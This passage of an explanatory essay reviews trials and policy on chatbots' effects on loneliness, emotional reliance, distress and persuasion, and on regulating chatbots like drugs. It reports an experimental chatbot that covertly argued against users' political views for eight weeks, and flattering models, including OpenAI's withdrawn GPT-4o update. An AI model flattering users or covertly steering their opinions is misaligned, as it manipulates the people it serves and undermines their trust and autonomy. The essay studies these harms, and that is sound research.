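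Private conversations also make experiments cleaner. People kept on an old version of a feed still see what updated users post, but someone kept on last month's chatbot sees only their own chats. Some spillover remains, since a person who confides in a chatbot may call their friends less. Few people use a chatbot only because their friends do, so comparing two versions is less likely to miss the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok and Instagram.

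Researchers can also build their own chatbot from a publicly available model and have volunteers use it for weeks. Researchers outside TikTok cannot recreate it this way, because they would also need its users and their videos.

Belli (2026) notes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that only the user and the company can see a chat, so an outside auditor may have to ask people to donate their conversations. The people with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to donate them. Auditors can still use test accounts, but a tester who poses as a teenager for an afternoon will miss problems that take weeks to develop. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread across many ordinary-looking messages.

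Emotional reliance is the hardest of these differences to assess. A user who comes back every night may be getting real comfort or may have stopped talking to anyone else, and the usage logs would look the same.

### What trials of chatbots have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran the best-known trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Unlike the users in Facebook's 2012 experiment, the participants gave explicit consent, as a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and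 Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports.

People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to use it more, and lonely people may choose to use a chatbot more. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. With about 109 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT leaves people lonelier than they would be without it.

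Other researchers have included such a group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. After 21 days they found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health, though a trial that small could detect only a large effect. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a study in which University of British Columbia psychologists gave nearly 300 first-year students one of three tasks for two weeks. Students who texted a fellow student they didn't know became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI companion did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

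In some earlier experiments with more favourable results, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that people felt less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. Both findings could be right, because a conversation can lift someone's mood for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a drug trial, because the researchers could set the dose. They adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

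In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people with a warm version felt about six points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship in future. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the estimate was precise enough that an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook is unlikely. The effects on attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that peak.

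Kirk and colleagues also calculated a "number needed to harm", a medical measure of how many people must receive a treatment for one additional person to be harmed. For every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers inferred this pattern from participants' ratings, and it is not a diagnosis. Still, a regulator could set a limit on a number like this much more easily than on "emotional reliance" in general. The trial also shows that a company could choose badly if it ended an A/B test after the first conversation, when the results would have strongly favoured the warm versions.

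### Giving up AI for two weeks

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half agreed to avoid AI assistants for two weeks, and the other half for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. Mood and broader well-being did not change detectably.

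Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company. Some said that without it they asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. If that explains the result, a reviewer who read all their chats might find nothing wrong, because the harm would come from conversations they didn't have with other people. A holdout with a loneliness questionnaire could detect this harm, which content moderation cannot.

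The finding needs to be replicated. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The trial was also small for an effect of this size.

A chatbot's effects may also depend on its design. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The flattering chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. But Zhao and colleagues cite the experiment as finding limited evidence of any change in general well-being, and Kirk's team found the same.

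The longer studies have not randomised participants. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. A study of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), linked sustained companionship to lower well-being and to less interaction with other people, which may explain the lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes a Stanford researcher comparing AI companionship to a "social snack". The comparison fits the short-lived benefits in the trials, but a year-long randomised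 study would test it much better.

None of these trials recruited schoolchildren, and none was large enough to detect a rare disaster.

### Counting users in distress

A company can look for rare cases in its own records. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates how many of the company's users show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number, at 800 million weekly users |
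|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

(OpenAI gave the percentages. It had announced the figure of 800 million users earlier that month.)

These figures show that the problem is big enough to deserve a regulator's attention, but not that ChatGPT caused any of it. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from many such people. The figures also do not show whether those people felt better or worse after the conversation.

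Comparing the rates from year to year would be risky as well. OpenAI warns that they may change as it refines its definitions, and that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are in danger. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would give a rate of 0.22%. If engineers made it stricter, so that it caught 70% and wrongly flagged one in two thousand, the reported rate would fall by nearly a third, to about 0.15%, although no user was any safer.

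The same detector would be much more useful in an experiment. If OpenAI gave a new model to a million randomly chosen users and kept another million on the old one, the detector's mistakes would affect both groups about equally. At a rate of 0.15%, the company could reliably detect a rise or fall of about a tenth in that rate without sending anyone a questionnaire. It would still have to check that the new model had changed how people felt, not just what they were willing to type.

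OpenAI has published more about its chatbot's replies than about their effects. It estimated that an update in October 2025 cut the share of replies that broke its guidelines by 65 to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* gives scores on deliberately difficult test conversations, where the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines itself, and clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. A good reply to a suicidal user is worth having, but nobody has yet shown how much a better score protects users. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes tests that simulate long conversations, which should at least catch replies that get worse as a conversation goes on.

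### Covert persuasion

Some critics fear that a chatbot could change its users' opinions without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

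The result of the open conversation fits earlier findings. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers assigned people to discuss British policies with an AI or a skilled human, typically for about 14 minutes, and the AI was more persuasive. The eight-week experiment suggests that such tests measure how persuasive a model can be when someone sets aside time to hear its argument, which is very different from its effect in ordinary use. A regulator who relied on these tests to assess a model before release would probably overestimate the political danger.

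This result is reassuring, but it covers only one policy and a chatbot that did not raise the subject itself. A company that wanted to influence an election could make its chatbot do so. The result also doesn't imply that short tests exaggerate emotional effects too. In Kirk's trial, a single conversation did not affect people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations did.

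### Chatbots sold as treatment

The FDA already applies something like the drug model to a few chatbots. It treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, and it judges intent largely by the maker's claims. A company therefore generally needs the agency's authorisation to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but not to sell one as a friend or a way to relax, even if users talk to it almost entirely about their depression.

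When the FDA's digital health advisers met to discuss such products in November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI. None was a mental health device based on generative AI, which composes its own replies.

A chatbot can be tested in a proper trial. In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. Over four weeks, participants with depression who used it reported that their symptoms fell by 51% on average, a much larger improvement than in a control group on a waiting list. The trial had 210 participants, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who get nothing may be disappointed, but the trial had a defined group of patients, a stated benefit and a measured result, which most chatbots lack.

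The claim-based rule perversely puts the burden of proof on the companies willing to make a testable claim. Woebot, a therapy app with mostly prewritten replies, shut down in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General-purpose chatbots, whose makers promise no treatment, didn't have to meet them. A user who can't get a product like Woebot will probably turn to one that nobody has tested as therapy. Regulators could reduce this problem by looking at how people use a chatbot as well as at its advertising. OpenAI's figures show that a company can estimate how people use its chatbot.

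### California's yearly reports and other laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs. Operators must publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

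From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. This is the part of the law closest to post-market surveillance, but it is weak. The number of referrals could rise because more users were in distress, because the software got better at detecting distress, or because the company had more users, and the law does not require the figures needed to distinguish these causes. An earlier draft would have required companies to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have revealed far more about the product, but legislators removed that requirement.

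New York has required crisis procedures and reminders since November 2025, but not yearly reports. Washington State passed a law in 2026 that also restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors in conversation. None of the three laws requires companies to find out whether their users are getting lonelier.

Proposals for a check before release go further. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill, AB 1064, that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the products were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The bill put the burden of proof on companies, much as drug law does. Newsom reasonably feared that it would amount to a ban, since no company can show that a chatbot will never say something harmful. A limit on how often a chatbot says such things in standard tests would be easier to meet.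 A federal bill introduced in October 2025, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that required a safety assessment when a company launched a humanlike companion, and another when the companion reached a million registered users. These requirements resemble Lubin and Gilbert's idea of duties that grow with the audience, but the draft did not call for a randomised comparison.

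### Will chatbots repeat the history of social media?

Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, thinks regulators are about to repeat with chatbots a mistake they made with social media. Social media companies gave outside researchers access when it suited them and later withdrew it. Twitter began charging for data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Chatbot companies now run their own safety tests and ask the public to trust the results. Belli argues that even the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly let a company choose its methods and decide what counts as harmful.

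His second lesson is about privacy. A feed has to infer from clicks that someone is ill or unhappy, but people tell a chatbot directly, and OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to some users. His third lesson is that if chatbot companies earn more when people talk for longer, they may design chatbots to encourage long conversations, just as feeds came to favour long viewing.

Belli's model is European food law, which defines "safe" and has public authorities check that food meets the definition. His case for outside inspection is convincing. Safety is harder to define for chatbots, because nobody knows how much warmth from a chatbot is dangerous. A legislature could still name the outcomes a company must measure and who checks them, and wait for better evidence before setting limits.

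The best reason to think chatbots will turn out differently is that their makers can change them directly. A company that wants a kinder feed has to work with whatever millions of people post, but a chatbot's maker can retrain it to stop flattering people, test the new version on the same conversations, and release it to everyone within weeks. Users can also switch to a rival without leaving their friends behind. Many pay a subscription, so their chatbot's maker does not need every extra minute of their attention.

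OpenAI's experience in April 2025 supports both sides. The company released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days, whereas the European Commission took nearly two years to reach a preliminary view on TikTok's addictive design. But OpenAI had released the update because users in its A/B tests seemed to like it, even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery at the time. People noticed the mistake quickly because the flattery was obvious to anyone who opened the app, but detecting a rise of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness requires a survey.
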